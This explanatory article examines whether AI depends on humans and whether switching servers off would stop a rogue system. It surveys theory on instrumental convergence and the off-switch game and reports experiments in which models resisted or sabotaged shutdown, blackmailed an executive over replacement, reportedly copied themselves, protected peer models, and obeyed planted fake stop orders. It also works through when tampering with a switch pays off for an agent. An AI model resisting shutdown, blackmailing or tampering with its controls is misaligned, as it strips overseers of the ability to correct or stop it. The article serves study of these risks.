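# Whether AI systems depend on humans to survive, and whether shutting down the servers would stop one that misbehaves

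## What does it mean for an AI system to depend on people?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that run on machines people own, power and repair. Researchers who worry about advanced AI discuss the risk of a rogue AI, a system that acts outside human control and against the intentions of its developers and users. A common reply is that such a system would depend on people to exist, so people could always turn it off. Those who make this reply often add that AI has no will to survive, because it did not evolve, and that it cannot reproduce.

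The idea that people could control a machine by cutting its power is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In a BBC radio talk in May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, the mathematician Alan Turing asked where people would stand if a machine came to think more intelligently than they do (Turing, 1951). He allowed that they could perhaps keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but said that even then they would feel "greatly humbled" as a species. He made this concession while discussing a danger that he called "remote but not astronomically remote".

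The best-known modern version comes from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who spoke at a press event in Paris in June 2023. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, quotes him dismissing an AI takeover as "a projection of human nature on machines" and adding that AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch. Geo News' *What makes Meta scientist Yann LeCun so sure AI is absolutely safe?*, which relays a fuller account from the BBC, shows that he was talking about a modest early system. He expected gradual progress, in which researchers might first build something about as powerful as a rat's brain, and he said this system would run in a data centre with an off switch. He said it was "preposterously ridiculous" to fear that scientists would turn on a superintelligent machine and see it take over the world within minutes. His remark is therefore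 better evidence of what he expected from early systems than of how he would stop a machine far more capable than its operators. For that case, his answer was not to build a system once you realise it is unsafe.

### What the off switch is attached to

A working AI system has several parts, which can be in different places. The first is a file of model weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. The file does nothing while it is only stored on a disk. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

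To get any output, someone has to load the file onto an inference server, which is a computer, usually with several specialised chips, running software that copies the weights into the chips' memory. When a user's text arrives, the server runs it through the weights, produces a word or a fragment of one, adds that to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Setting this up well takes some skill. LMSYS's *Infer-forge* (2026), a post about tuning a serving program called SGLang, defines a deployment by its model, workload, performance targets, arrangement of machines, software version and chips, and warns that a change which improves one deployment can make another worse. Although the post is about improving performance rather than getting a model to run at all, someone who has only the weights still needs a suitable computer and serving software to have a working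 system.

A model behind a server only turns input into output. To make an agent, which can take a series of actions, a developer adds an agent harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines the harness as the part that makes the agent run, and designing it includes deciding when the agent should stop and what happens after an error. The harness works in a loop. It sends the server the agent's instructions and a record of the work so far. The model's output names a tool, such as a web search or a command to run. The harness then runs the tool, adds the result to the record, and calls the server again.

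The harness reaches the model over a network. Developers give the harness the server's web address, the model's name and any credentials the server requires, according to the handbook of the software company Modular. An agent's harness can therefore run on a laptop in Lisbon while the model's weights are on a server in Iowa. The agent's owner can also change the address and continue the same job, from the same notes, with a different model.

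The servers sit in a data centre with racks, cooling, network links and a supply of electricity. A popular commercial model runs as many copies at once, on many servers, often in more than one building. "Switching it off" could therefore mean closing one harness, cancelling one customer's credentials, stopping every server that runs the model, or cutting the power to a whole site, none of which changes or deletes the model's file on disk.

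### Stopping and deleting

When a server stops, it loses the contents of its chips' memory and any calculation under way. The stored weights don't change, so anyone who loads them again gets the same model, whereas an animal whose processes all stop is dead.

Agents can resume too, because engineers plan for interruptions. The hosting company Cloudflare describes a set-up in which losing the machine ends the agent's current step, but a developer can choose to have that step run again. The agent's files are restored from a saved snapshot, though it may lose any changes made after that snapshot. This is ordinary protection against crashes, but it also brings an agent back after a deliberate stop unless the operator disables the recovery.

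Deleting a model takes more work, since someone must find and erase every copy of the weights, including the backups. Developers also have reasons to keep the weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full retirement process under that promise. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept offering it to paying users of its chat service, and to programmers on request (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*).

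An operator loses little by stopping a model that can be restarted later, which ought to make stopping it an easier decision. But the model stays stopped only as long as everyone who has a copy of its weights wants it to. Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so no one can list all the people who have a copy.

### Three ways of needing people

Hosting dependence means relying on whoever controls the machines a system runs on. For example, if a hosting company closes a small shop's account, the shop's website disappears, even if the shop has always paid its bills on time.

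An AI system depends on people economically when it needs them to pay for its computing. A prepaid phone stops making calls when the credit runs out, even if the network is working and nobody objects to the calls. AI models go out of service for similar reasons. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available is roughly proportional to the number it serves, and according to its *Model deprecations*, it retires old models to make room for new ones.

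Industrial dependence is reliance on human labour for power, repairs, spare parts and new chips. Similarly, a motorist who owns a car and has money in the bank still needs refineries, tyre factories and garages to keep driving. In January 2026, Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, described a "self-sufficient" population of AI systems that would be free of this dependence. They would have chips, power plants and robots that could keep the whole supply chain running, so they could go on copying themselves indefinitely even if every human died. This would include mining quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips and constructing buildings to hold them. In her view, AI systems clearly lack these abilities today.

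Under her definition, both what AI can do and how people have arranged the economy determine whether AI systems are dependent. AI systems able to run power stations would still be dependent if people kept running the stations by hand, at least until the systems had built and deployed enough robots to take over.

One kind of dependence can change while the other two stay the same. A copy of a model that moved from its developer's servers to a rented machine elsewhere would have escaped its original host but would depend on a new one. It would still need someone to pay the rent, and would need the chip industry as much as before. The three kinds also take effect at different speeds. A host can stop a process at once, an unpaid bill takes effect when the supplier cuts off service, and a shortage of spare parts matters only after something breaks.

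More important, an AI system can depend on people without depending on the people who want to stop it. If a criminal group, a careless customer or a hostile government controls the server, the system depends fully on that host, but this dependence does not protect anyone else.

### The reassurance in four claims

People who offer the reassurance tend to run four claims together:

1. An AI system has no drive to survive.
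2. It cannot reproduce.
3. It runs on machines that people can switch off.
4. It needs upkeep that only people can provide.

Any one of these could be false while the other three were true, and the consequences would differ a good deal.

Suppose that only the claim about drive is false. The system then acts to keep itself running, perhaps only because staying on helps it finish a task. It cannot copy itself, and its operators still control the machines, so the switch works when they use it. But because the system is no longer indifferent to the switch, they would have to allow for the chance that it hides faults or argues against a shutdown. They might also be deciding whether to stop it from reports it had written.

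If instead AI systems can copy themselves but have no drive to survive, they would do so when a person ordered it or as a step in an assigned task. Computer worms have spread for decades without such a drive. Each copy of an AI system would still run on a machine that someone owns and can switch off. But the machines could have many different owners, some of them unaware that they were running a copy, and somebody would have to find every copy before asking the owners to shut them down.

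The third claim matters most to the conclusion. Suppose people cannot switch the machines off, because the owner refuses or nobody knows where they are. A harmful system then keeps doing what it was doing. It does not spread or defend itself, and it eventually stops for lack of repairs or electricity. People could stop it sooner by withholding either, with some disruption to everyone else who uses the same grid or suppliers. The system's need for upkeep therefore gives people a second way to stop it, but this way is slow and poorly targeted, and "people can always switch it off" is no longer true in the sense most listeners would understand.

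If only the claim about upkeep were false, the least would change in the short run, because a data centre maintained by robots can still lose its power. But AI systems would have less to lose if people were gone. Cotra observes that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they killed every last person, or they would destroy themselves too. This restrains only a system that acts to preserve itself, which is in tension with the first claim, because a system with no drive to survive has nothing to lose by destroying the people who maintain it. Cotra also does not think that needing people for upkeep rules out every kind of takeover. She finds it plausible that AI systems could control the world while people still did key physical work for them.

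The more serious cases combine failures. For example, a system that acts to stay running and can also copy itself has a reason to put a copy beyond its operators' reach before they shut it down. How such a case ends could depend on money, which none of the four claims covers, because a copy on a rented machine lasts only while someone, or the copy itself, pays for it.

People who find AI's dependence reassuring rely on different claims. LeCun has defended the first and the third, and he argued the first at greater length with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in 2019. Blake Richards and his co-authors, writing in the magazine *Noema*, appeal to AI's need for human industry. Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, debate that need in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee gives AI systems less than a 10% chance of sustaining themselves without people within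 20 years, while Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and complain that almost none of them discuss the chips, server farms and investment that AI requires. That gap in the literature does not show that an off switch would work. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the most prominent of those who are worried. They shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, and Taylor reports their public warnings alongside his dismissal. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* that the danger does not require superintelligence, because AI systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources.

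## Does an AI that never evolved have any reason to preserve itself?

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article, LeCun and Zador compare AI with animals to argue that AI has no drive to survive. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, so intelligence does not determine what the goal is. Natural selection gave animals the goals of surviving and breeding, which are instincts in even the simplest nervous systems, and intelligence spread because it helped animals achieve them. AI systems have no such history, so in AI "intelligence and survival are decoupled", and people can set whatever goals they like. LeCun and Zador conclude that we greatly overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover.

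They add that even among evolved animals, intelligence does not always bring a drive to dominate. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, and orangutans live mostly alone. But an off switch raises the question of survival rather than dominance, and an elephant that doesn't try to dominate others still runs from danger.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry made the argument more fully in March 2026, in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*. He argues that animals' goals all trace back to what helped their ancestors pass on their genes, and that an animal must stay alive to pursue nearly any of them. Because people until recently knew only goal-seekers of this kind, he says, they assume that a machine with a goal must also hold on to it in every situation and against all interference. His counterexample is the chess engine, which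 picks the moves most likely to win but doesn't resist a reboot, even when it is one move from checkmate.

LeCun, Zador and Boudry hold that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal. So does the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the case for worrying about superintelligence. The two sides disagree about what follows once a system has a goal. Self-preserving behaviour might come from the goal itself, from selection among AI systems, or from imitation of what people write.

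### Staying on as part of the job

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued the other side, also starting with chess. Omohundro (2008) claimed that a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took special care. He explained why in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), replying to roboticists who tell nervous onlookers that they can always unplug the machine. The robot ranks possible futures by how much good chess they contain. A future in which someone has unplugged it contains none, so the robot adopts the subgoal of preventing that future. The AI researcher Stuart Russell made the same point about a robot sent for coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016, *The Off-Switch Game*).

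Omohundro and Boudry can both be right about chess. A chess engine on a laptop represents board positions and chooses among legal moves. It has no way to represent being unplugged and no move that would prevent it, so it cannot take shutdown into account. Omohundro's robot chooses among physical actions and predicts their effects, including what would happen if someone tried to unplug it. An agent built on a language model is closer to the robot, because it may read an email about its own replacement and its harness lets it run commands that affect other programs.

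An example shows how strong the reason could be. Suppose an agent has a ten-step task, with a 5% chance at each step that someone stops it for good. Its chance of finishing is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. If the finished task is worth 1 and an unfinished one is worth nothing, the agent's expected value (the average result, weighted by probability) is also 0.60. With no chance of being stopped, it would be 1. An agent that maximises expected value would therefore give up as much as 0.40 of the task's value to remove that chance, even if it had no fear or wish to live. The reason is stronger for longer tasks. With the same 5% chance at each step, an agent would finish a fifty-step task only about 8% of the time.

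The 0.40 is an upper limit, because tampering with a switch has drawbacks too. If there is a 50% chance that the operators notice and cancel the job, tampering is worth 0.50, and the agent does better to keep working. The agent also loses much less from a stop if it can resume later from saved files.

### How far the reason generalises

Omohundro and Bostrom claimed that an agent with almost any goal would try to survive, gain resources, improve its abilities and keep its present goals from being changed. Philosophers call this the instrumental convergence thesis because it holds that agents with very different goals would converge on the same means.

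In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the thesis with decision theory. He first separates two claims that people tend to conflate: that survival would be useful to an agent, and that the agent would rationally pursue it. A billion dollars would help him with his own aims, he observes, but he is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money. Whether to pursue something depends on what it would require, the chance of failure and the alternatives.

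Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires nobody knows. He gives every way the world could turn out a random score for how well it would satisfy her. All outcomes have the same expected score, high and low scores are equally likely, and one outcome's score carries no information about another's. Under these assumptions, when Sia faces a one-off decision between two options, such as staying on or accepting a shutdown, she is equally likely to prefer either one.

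The odds change when one option leads to further choices. Suppose a shutdown leads to a single outcome, while staying on lets Sia pick later from nine others. She accepts the shutdown only if its outcome beats all nine, and with random scores the chance of that is one in ten. Gallow proves a general bias towards options that open up more choices. He also finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance and, in many decisions, a bias towards keeping present desires.

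Gallow denies that any of this amounts to a bias towards survival, and offers a counterexample. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices than the safe option does, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to play. The example is sound, but it depends on a game in which only the player who risks death gets further choices. An ordinary shutdown ends an agent's choices, so his own result implies a bias towards staying on.

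The assumption that goals are drawn at random is easier to question. In an online exchange with critics, Gallow said this was where he could see room for objection, and asked them which distribution he should use instead. Developers don't choose goals at random. They train systems to do tasks, and a system usually has to be running to do them, so a system with such a goal has more reason to stay on than the even odds suggest. But developers can also train a system to stop when told, which gives it less reason to stay on.

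Critics dispute even the means that Gallow finds most plausible, keeping one's desires. Keeping them matters to shutdown because people may stop a system to retrain it. Southan, Ward and Semler argued in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it and so does not fail to take the means to any goal it still holds.

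Several researchers have proved mathematical results, known as power-seeking theorems, that are meant to make instrumental convergence precise. The philosopher David Thorstad sets out five challenges to them in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for AI disempowering humanity needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes one. He may well be right, but the example of the ten-step agent doesn't depend on a general thesis about power, because that agent has only one task and one obstacle.

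Even if these criticisms are right, an agent has a reason to prevent a shutdown if its goal depends on what happens afterwards, if it can foresee the shutdown and prevent it with less harm to that goal than the shutdown would cause, and if nothing else in its goals counts against doing so. An AI that never evolved can meet all these conditions, so LeCun and Zador's conclusion does not follow from their premise. But this does not show how often real systems will meet the conditions, and it does not support the idea that every intelligent machine will resist being shut down.

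### Designing the reason away

Boudry suggests writing goals that never meet the conditions. In the Human Progress essay, he proposes telling a system to pursue its objective only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. He would also consider adding a clause that sets its reward to zero if it ever resists a shutdown.

In the ten-step example, a clause that worked perfectly would reduce the value of tampering to 0, so the agent would carry on, which is worth 0.60. But if someone has to notice the resistance before the penalty applies, tampering is worth 1 minus the chance of detection, which is more than 0.60 whenever the operators would catch fewer than 40% of attempts. The wording "only while it is running" also needs care, because a system that scores a point for every hour of good work loses points when it stops early and so still has a reason to keep going. The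 designer has to arrange the scoring so that stopping doesn't lower the system's score. Nate Soares and three colleagues attempted something like this in 2015. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best Soares's group could achieve was a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried making the robot unsure what people want. In their off-switch game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U, which may be negative. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it (U) or switch the robot off (0). The robot's only aim is to benefit the human, but it doesn't know U and can only assign probabilities to its possible values.

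Write π(U) for the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and E for the average over the robot's beliefs. The robot's incentive to wait is then

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of acting at once or switching off, whichever is higher. Waiting is the best choice when Δ is above zero.

Suppose the robot thinks its action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a human who always judges correctly, the human permits the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is 6 more than the best alternative. The robot gains by leaving the switch working because it learns from the human's decision whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove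 that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either harmful or beneficial.

The incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more confident or the human less reliable. In the table, the payoffs stay at +10 and −20 while the robot's confidence varies. The last column assumes that the human is equally likely to misjudge good and bad actions.

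| Robot's belief that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless human | Human error rate above which waiting is no longer best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% (the robot then switches itself off) |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% (the robot then acts without asking) |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% (the robot then acts without asking) |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | any error at all |

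A robot that is certain about its goal gains nothing by letting a faultless human switch it off, and loses something if the human is fallible. Sometimes a robot should be designed to ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly certain about its goal would have the same reason to ignore a sensible adult who tried to switch it off.

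They derive a more general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with average μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ is how much more likely the human is to permit an action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term increases with the robot's uncertainty and the human's good judgement. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the switch went off at random, as in a lightning strike. If the human presses the switch without regard to the action's value, the robot has no reason to wait.

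Designers cannot simply make the robot as doubtful as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original result as a fine balance, since a robot with too much doubt has a strong incentive to ask permission but is too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that doubt reduces usefulness more steeply when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that their model is limited because the robot can learn about U only from whether the human switches it off. A robot that could learn about U in some other way might disable the switch, gather the information it needed, and then decide for itself.

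The game therefore shows that an intelligent agent can have a positive reason to accept an off switch, which counts against the claim that resistance is inevitable. But the result depends on assuming a robot that already aims to benefit the human and is unsure what would do so. Training a model to complete tasks does not by itself produce such a robot. The incentive may also weaken as AI improves, because a more capable system could have good reason to trust its own judgement, and people would find its plans harder to assess.

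### Selection by developers and customers

Even if most designers wanted machines indifferent to shutdown, competition might favour machines that were not. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection doesn't require genes or cells. He uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems seem to meet all three. Companies build different models, reuse designs and data from earlier ones, copy their rivals' successes, and lose customers to better products. AI systems don't have to copy themselves for this to work, because Hendrycks counts imitation by the next generation as inheritance.

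Hendrycks asks the reader to imagine two AI systems, one easy to deactivate and the other so bound up with daily operations that removing it is a nuisance. People will remove the first kind more often, so the second kind stays in use and shapes what comes next. This can happen without either system intending it. Hendrycks thinks a system could also encourage this, for example by arguing that an easily reached off switch makes it less reliable.

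In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions but reject the conclusion. They argue that the conditions are a bare minimum, and that a process that meets them can be more or less Darwinian. Engineers borrow ideas across rival product lines and make large, planned changes, whereas evolution in the wild mostly works by small, unplanned ones. Above all, people decide which systems to develop and release. They compare this to domestication, which biologists usually define by human control over an animal's reproduction. Breeders select for the traits they want, rather than for whatever helps a creature survive and reproduce, as blind selection does. Dog breeders, for example, produced docile dogs by refusing to breed from animals that bit people.

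They also don't think that fierce competition between companies must produce aggressive products. In *The Selfish Machine*, a plain summary of the paper, Boudry (2025) points to aviation, where airlines compete hard but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines they think are unsafe. The comparison works best for faults that customers can see. Plane crashes are widely reported, but an AI's tendency to obstruct a shutdown may stay hidden until somebody attempts one. The system Hendrycks describes, which is difficult to remove because it is closely integrated, is even harder to weed out, since customers may like that integration.

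Boudry and Friederich consider whether a clever system could work out what its breeders are selecting for and hide its real aims. They reply that only an already selfish system would do this, so selection cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but the ten-step agent shows that a motive could have another source, and Boudry and Friederich leave instrumental convergence outside the scope of their paper. They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since an army could breed AI weapons for lethality just as some breeders have bred dogs for aggression.

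A faster kind of selection happens during training, where an automatic procedure keeps the changes to a model's weights that raise its score. If an interrupted run scores nothing, the procedure will tend to keep changes that make interruptions rarer, whether or not any developer intended it. Developers can guard against this to some extent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe 2016 work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, in which some learning methods reach the same behaviour as they would without interruptions, provided there are limits on how often interruptions happen.

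The two sides agree about what would happen if people lost control of the copying. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", after domestic animals that escape and choose their own mates. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision, and the copies varied enough, blind selection could take over and favour those hardest to remove. LeCun and Zador's premise that AI systems did not evolve would then no longer hold. Because of this risk, Boudry thinks that self-replicating AI should probably be banned.

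### Learning from people who did evolve

Boudry notes in his 2025 summary that cattle and pigs still kick and struggle when distressed, even after thousands of years of domestication. Breeders started with wild animals and never fully removed the instinct. An AI system has no wild ancestor, but a language model learns to continue an enormous body of text written by people, who evolved by natural selection and often write about danger, death, bargaining and escape.

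Some of that writing is about machines that fight back. In the personal newsletter *Virtual Intelligence and the Will to Survive*, chorrocks traces this story from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* to HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A model that has learned from such stories may follow their plot and resist when it reads in a prompt that engineers plan to shut it down.

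In the best-known case, a simulation by Anthropic, a Claude model acting as a company's email agent threatened to expose an executive's affair unless he cancelled its replacement. Boudry says the set-up pointed heavily towards blackmail and presented the replacement as a kind of death, so the model continued the story. In a related criticism, Costa (2026) argues in *The Ghost in the Grammar* that the researchers project intentions, personas and even feelings onto AI systems, which affects both how they construct their tests and how they read the results.

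On this explanation, the AI isn't scheming, but it still behaves as if it were. Boudry himself says that role-play that works just like deception is reason enough not to give today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts. If an agent with a real email account sent a blackmail message, a real person would receive it, whether the agent was scheming or playing a role.

Knowing which explanation is right would help people predict or prevent the behaviour. If a model is imitating stories, it should resist more often when a prompt reads like a thriller and less often when the prompt reads like a routine maintenance notice. If it resists in order to finish its task, the wording should matter less. It should resist mainly when a shutdown would leave the task unfinished, and stop resisting when it has nothing left to do.

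## Do today's systems act to avoid being switched off?

Current AI agents nearly always stop when someone tells them to. In the newest large test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) interrupted seven models partway through software jobs and collected 63,000 responses. The agent did something other than stop in about 2% of them.

### Stop orders in the middle of a job

The researchers took a record of an agent at work, inserted a message telling the agent to stop, and asked the model under test for its next move. They used 50 jobs from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (tasks at a computer's command line) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions of developers working with a coding agent). Each model received six different stop messages at ten points in each job. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the message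 came from its operator, and then stop, postpone or refuse. Carrying on with the work also counted as a failure to stop.

The researchers removed the signature check in smaller runs, with 300 responses per model on each of the first two collections. They also hid 32 fake stop orders in files and data that each agent would read during its job. The right response to these fake orders was to carry on with the job.

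| Model | Failed to stop, developer sessions (with check) | Failed to stop, Terminal-Bench (with check) | Failed to stop, Terminal-Bench (no check) | Fake orders obeyed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.1% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.8% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
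| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Whether an agent stops depends a good deal on whether it can tell who is giving the order. Fable 5 never ignored a stop order on Terminal-Bench when it could check the sender, but it ignored nearly a quarter of them without that check. It also obeyed only one of the 32 fake orders, while Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed most real orders and most fake ones. A company whose agents read email from strangers would want some of Fable 5's caution. But caution may not fully explain the ignored orders, because in 77% of the failures without the check, the agent kept working and never registered a refusal.

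Some agents carried on even after the check had confirmed that the order was real. These cases make up 61% of the failures in the developer sessions, but less than 1% of all responses in each of the three collections. A few were probably mistakes, since in 18.5% of the failures in developer sessions the agent agreed to stop and then chose the action for postponing.

When agents gave a reason for carrying on, it was often the task itself. In 12% to 26% of the failures, depending on the collection, the agent said that the task took priority. In others, it said that the work was nearly finished. After a message that it had used 95% of its budget and must terminate, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On the software bugs, DeepSeek's failure rate rose from 1.6% near the start of a task to 6.1% near the end. In all three collections, agents failed least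 often when the message said that the requesting team had cancelled the task. This would be expected if agents carry on to finish the work, since a cancelled task no longer needs finishing. However, stated reasons are weak evidence by themselves, and in about half of the failures on software bugs the agent gave none.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models rate, from 0 to 1, how likely each record was to come from an evaluation. With the stop order included, the benchmark jobs scored 0.95 or higher. The developer sessions scored 0.79, close to the average of 0.81 for records of genuine use. The developer sessions are therefore the better guide to ordinary work, and four of the seven models stopped every time in those sessions.

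The test measures only how an agent responds to a stop order, so an agent that talked its operator out of ever sending one would get a perfect score. This is a large gap, which the researchers acknowledge.

### A switch the agent can reach

In an earlier experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues, working with the non-profit Palisade Research, gave agents the chance to interfere with their shutdown by putting the shutdown program on the same computer as the task. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls this the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

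Three 2025 models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instructions about it. When told to comply with a shutdown, GPT-5 resisted in 0% of runs, o3 in 2% and Grok 4 in 72%. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to comply even if this interfered with its current task, but in only 2% when told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. The newer Grok 4.6 failed to stop in at most 0.4% of responses in the main ShutdownMod test, although that test gave it no switch to tamper with.

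Google DeepMind researchers who study how models work internally replied that the models had received two conflicting instructions and hadn't been told which took priority. They built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each version, counting anything except immediate compliance as a failure. The model complied in 7% of runs when the prompt didn't mention shutdown and in 84% when the prompt told it to allow shutdown. When the prompt also said that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply, it complied every time. Thorstad reports that the result held for three models, even when the researchers told them that a more capable system would replace them.

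The reply's most useful evidence comes from its control condition, in which the shutdown order arrived after the model had submitted its answers. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 of theirs. A model that valued staying on for its own sake should have resisted at least occasionally, though 1,000 runs without resistance are still consistent with a true resistance rate of up to about 0.3%. A member of the Palisade team has since agreed that the resistance comes largely from something like a drive to complete the task, rather than a general motive to survive.

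Gemini's written reasoning suggests another cause. In a third of the runs where it failed to comply in the original version, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. This was a sensible guess, because the maths was easy and the message was strange.

Thorstad thinks the Palisade results give little reason to expect resistance in a catastrophe, because the researchers used a single, harmless task, clearer instructions removed the behaviour, and most of the resistance came from Grok 4. But Grok 4 accounted for most of it only after the researchers added an instruction to comply. Without that instruction, three of the most capable models resisted nearly every time, and many operators would not think to add one before starting a job. His objection to relying on one task is also somewhat weaker than when he wrote in June 2026, because ShutdownMod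 has since found occasional failures across 150 ordinary jobs.

### Threats of replacement

Anthropic's researchers tested whether a conflict of goals caused the blackmail in their 2025 simulation, in which a model learned from company emails that it would be replaced. They gave the models no explicit goal, and the emails said the replacement system would have the same priorities as the old one. Most of the models tested still resorted to blackmail. Some wrote that they could not verify the claim about the replacement, and some that self-preservation was critical. The researchers suspected a mixture of causes, including a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up.

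This experiment fits the task explanation worst of all, because a replacement with the same priorities would have carried on the same work. But Boudry's objection that the set-up pointed towards blackmail applies here too.

Geoffrey Hinton made another replacement test famous. In a July 2025 lecture, he said that a chatbot had copied itself to another server when it learned that researchers would replace it, and he concluded that it really didn't want to be shut down. Quanta Magazine's April 2026 essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* connects the story to a test by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception. Apollo instructed the model to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and told it that nothing else mattered. The model then read company documents saying that the firm was abandoning renewable energy and shutting the model down. Hinton told the magazine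 that he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's safety report on Claude 4.

That criticism of the test is fair, since a model that did nothing would have been disobeying its instructions. But it doesn't explain away the ShutdownMod results, where the prompts described routine programming work and nobody told the agents to succeed no matter what.

Models have also acted to protect other models. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study of this behaviour, which the researchers call "peer preservation". They suggest that models may be following patterns in human writing, in which people protect family, friends and even strangers. They also say models might be generally averse to harming other agents. Neither explanation requires a model to value its own survival. The finding is also hard to explain if models resist shutdown only to finish their own tasks, unless the second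 model was helping with the work.

### Hunger in a simulated world

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents in a game world without giving them a task or goal. The agents moved around a grid, used up energy and died when it ran out. The prompt listed the rules, including that an agent could share energy with others or kill them to take theirs.

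In the harshest version, two agents stood side by side with little energy and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each did so in 50%. The other five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave energy away in 83.3% of trials. When the researchers added one sentence to the prompt saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%.

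Masumori and Ikegami take this as evidence that models absorb genuine survival instincts from human writing. However, every rate they report is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition, so GPT-4o's attacks probably fell from five to one. The behavior also looks more like sensitivity to the kind of story in the prompt than an instinct, because one sentence mostly removes it.

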